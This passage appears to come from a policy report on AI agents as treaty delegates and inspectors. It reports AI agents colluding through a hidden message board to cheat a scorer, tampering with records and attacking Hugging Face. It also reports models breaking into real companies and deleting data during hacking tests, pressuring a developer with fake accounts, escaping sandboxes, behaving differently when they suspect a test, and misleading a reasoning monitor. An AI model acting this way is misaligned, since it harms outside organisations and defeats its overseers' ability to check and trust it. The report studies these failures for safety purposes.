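Gwern expects agents to replace tools because agents are more profitable and more intelligent. The argument about profit relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the slowest step takes up more of the total time. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake.

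Suppose the treaty talks take 40 exchanges of proposals, and each proposal takes an AI system a minute to write and officials four hours to approve. The exchanges take about 160 working hours, of which a faster AI system could save at most 40 minutes. If both governments let AI delegates bargain within limits fixed in advance, the exchanges would take 40 minutes. But Amdahl's law still applies, because the delegates speed up only the bargaining. If ratification takes another six months, they shorten the whole process from about seven months to six.

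The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more when it can choose what to read, calculate and try. An agent can also match any tool by choosing not to act, if it has learned when to hold back. AlphaBet, the forecaster trained to find its own evidence, improved somewhat by choosing better articles, but much more by judging them better. Searching published news is also a much milder action than making an offer to a foreign government, so Ardia could allow only the search.

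Experience since 2016 supports the argument about profit. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026 such access was routine and had made the company's developers more productive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that developers could not keep their systems passive just by wanting to, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

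Of the four tasks, negotiation probably gains most from agents. Two delegates can test thousands of offers against each other, which could matter a great deal when talks have to finish within hours, for example after an AI incident that looks like an attack. Monitoring comes next, because an inspector that designs its own follow-up tests can catch tricks that a fixed program would miss. Forecasting needs little beyond permission to search. Risk communication can work by only answering questions, although a campaign would win more votes with an agent that decided whom to contact and when. No experiment has compared delegates with advisers in treaty talks, so this ranking is a judgement.

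### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break a particular program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found when they investigated what followed.

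One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat. They had a general method within four hours, then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, partly by tampering with records. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

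In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They mistakenly feared that it would fail them for obvious cheating. They seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. According to beSpacific's 2026 repost of the full report, the three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not OpenAI's safeguards. The motive is therefore well documented, but how training produced it is not. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine how such motives arise.

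Each of these agents had a small job and caused damage because of how far it would go to get a good score. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others, so their assigned jobs no longer limited them at all. If an agent negotiating a treaty were scored on whether the other side signs, it would have a similar reason to interfere with the scoring.

The message board also casts doubt on using two inspection programs from competing developers and investigating wherever they disagree. That check works only if the programs cannot communicate, and OpenAI's agents communicated through the board when they were supposed to be working separately. But the case is weak evidence of how often a treaty adviser would misbehave, because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, and most of the activity came from an unusually persistent internal model.

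### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents from its own hacking tests. Each model again had to retrieve a flag, this time from a machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic describes seven runs in all, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

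| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
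| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | Decided the internet was a replica, and later realised its mistake |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it also blamed the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and their biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The investigators reran Mythos 5 from points midway through its attack, with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the investigators added clues that the attack was unauthorised. They found no single cause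 in training, and no sign that any model had goals beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to escape oversight.

These assignments were less limited than they look, because none of the four prompts said which systems were in scope, and the Opus 4.6 model apparently had no way to stop. Ardia and Belmar could write better instructions, but stating the scope seems to help less than they might hope. Anthropic later built tests, including an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In its re-creation of the flag exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time.

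The same danger exists in a negotiation with no possible deal. Suppose Ardia's delegate has orders to get at least 12 surprise inspections a year, and Belmar will never accept more than 10. The delegate should report that the talks have failed, but a reckless one might invent a threat or search Belmar's files for something to trade. Anthropic describes a test closer to bargaining, in which Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and then found excuses for doing it in a simulated business. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

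In a separate case, the UK's AISI gave Mythos 5 a similar flag exercise with internet access, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. The model turned to manipulation even though its assignment was purely technical. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened internet controls and began monitoring runs as they happen.

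Such behaviour can be rare and still matter to a treaty. In its first review, Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If Ardia and Belmar had AI agents inspect 500 sites every week, the agents would make 26,000 runs a year, and the parties could expect roughly one serious incident a year at that rate. The rate for inspectors could be far lower, since nobody would ask them to attack anything.

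Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This supports the argument for tools, because a program with no connection to the outside cannot attack a company by mistake. But the testers believed they had cut the connection, so the treaty's inspectors would have to check the isolation. A delegate cannot work in isolation.

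### Fewer oversteps in newer models

Anthropic has since built Siren, a test of whether models leave a sandbox during ordinary work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how the test gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside would help them finish. The instructions may stress urgency, but they neither ask nor allow the model to leave. Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation.

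*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives the rate of unauthorised use as 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2. These newest models still reached outside the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Combined with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action, these instructions cut unauthorised use to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models tested. Ardia could give its delegate similar instructions and treat a report of failure as completing the task.

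Anthropic does not treat these rates as estimates of risk in real use. It has not established why the newer models do better, but it suspects that training on boundaries played a part. Its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in normal use found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and the misbehaviour was aimed at completing the user's task. That figure counts single outputs, so the rate for a whole job lasting many hours could be higher.

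### When the model suspects a test

Models may also behave better in tests because they recognise them. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or this recognition explains the better behaviour of newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports results from Anthropic's audits, in which investigators examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, 36% from Opus 5.5 and 32% from Opus 5, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantial choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction.

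The size of the effect depends on how many tests a model recognises. Suppose a model oversteps in 1% of test scenarios and behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects 43% of the scenarios, it oversteps in 1/0.57, or about 1.8%, of the rest, which is still low. If it suspects 95%, it oversteps in 20% of the rest. A fairly safe delegate and a dangerous one could therefore both score 1%.

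Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a system behave worse. Mythos 5 justified its attack by insisting that the real internet was a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions in Anthropic's re-creation only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A delegate that mistook real treaty talks for an exercise might see no harm in lying to Belmar.

Governments could have another AI system watch the delegate. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the monitor reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. AISI's tests suggest that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Anthropic found that a monitor of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real. But Anthropic's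 monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Ardia and Belmar could get better evidence by letting their delegates settle small real disputes, such as the schedule for replacing broken sensors. A delegate that suspected it was being tested would be wrong, and officials could see how it behaved when its actions had consequences. They would still not know whether it would behave the same way when a military exemption was at stake.
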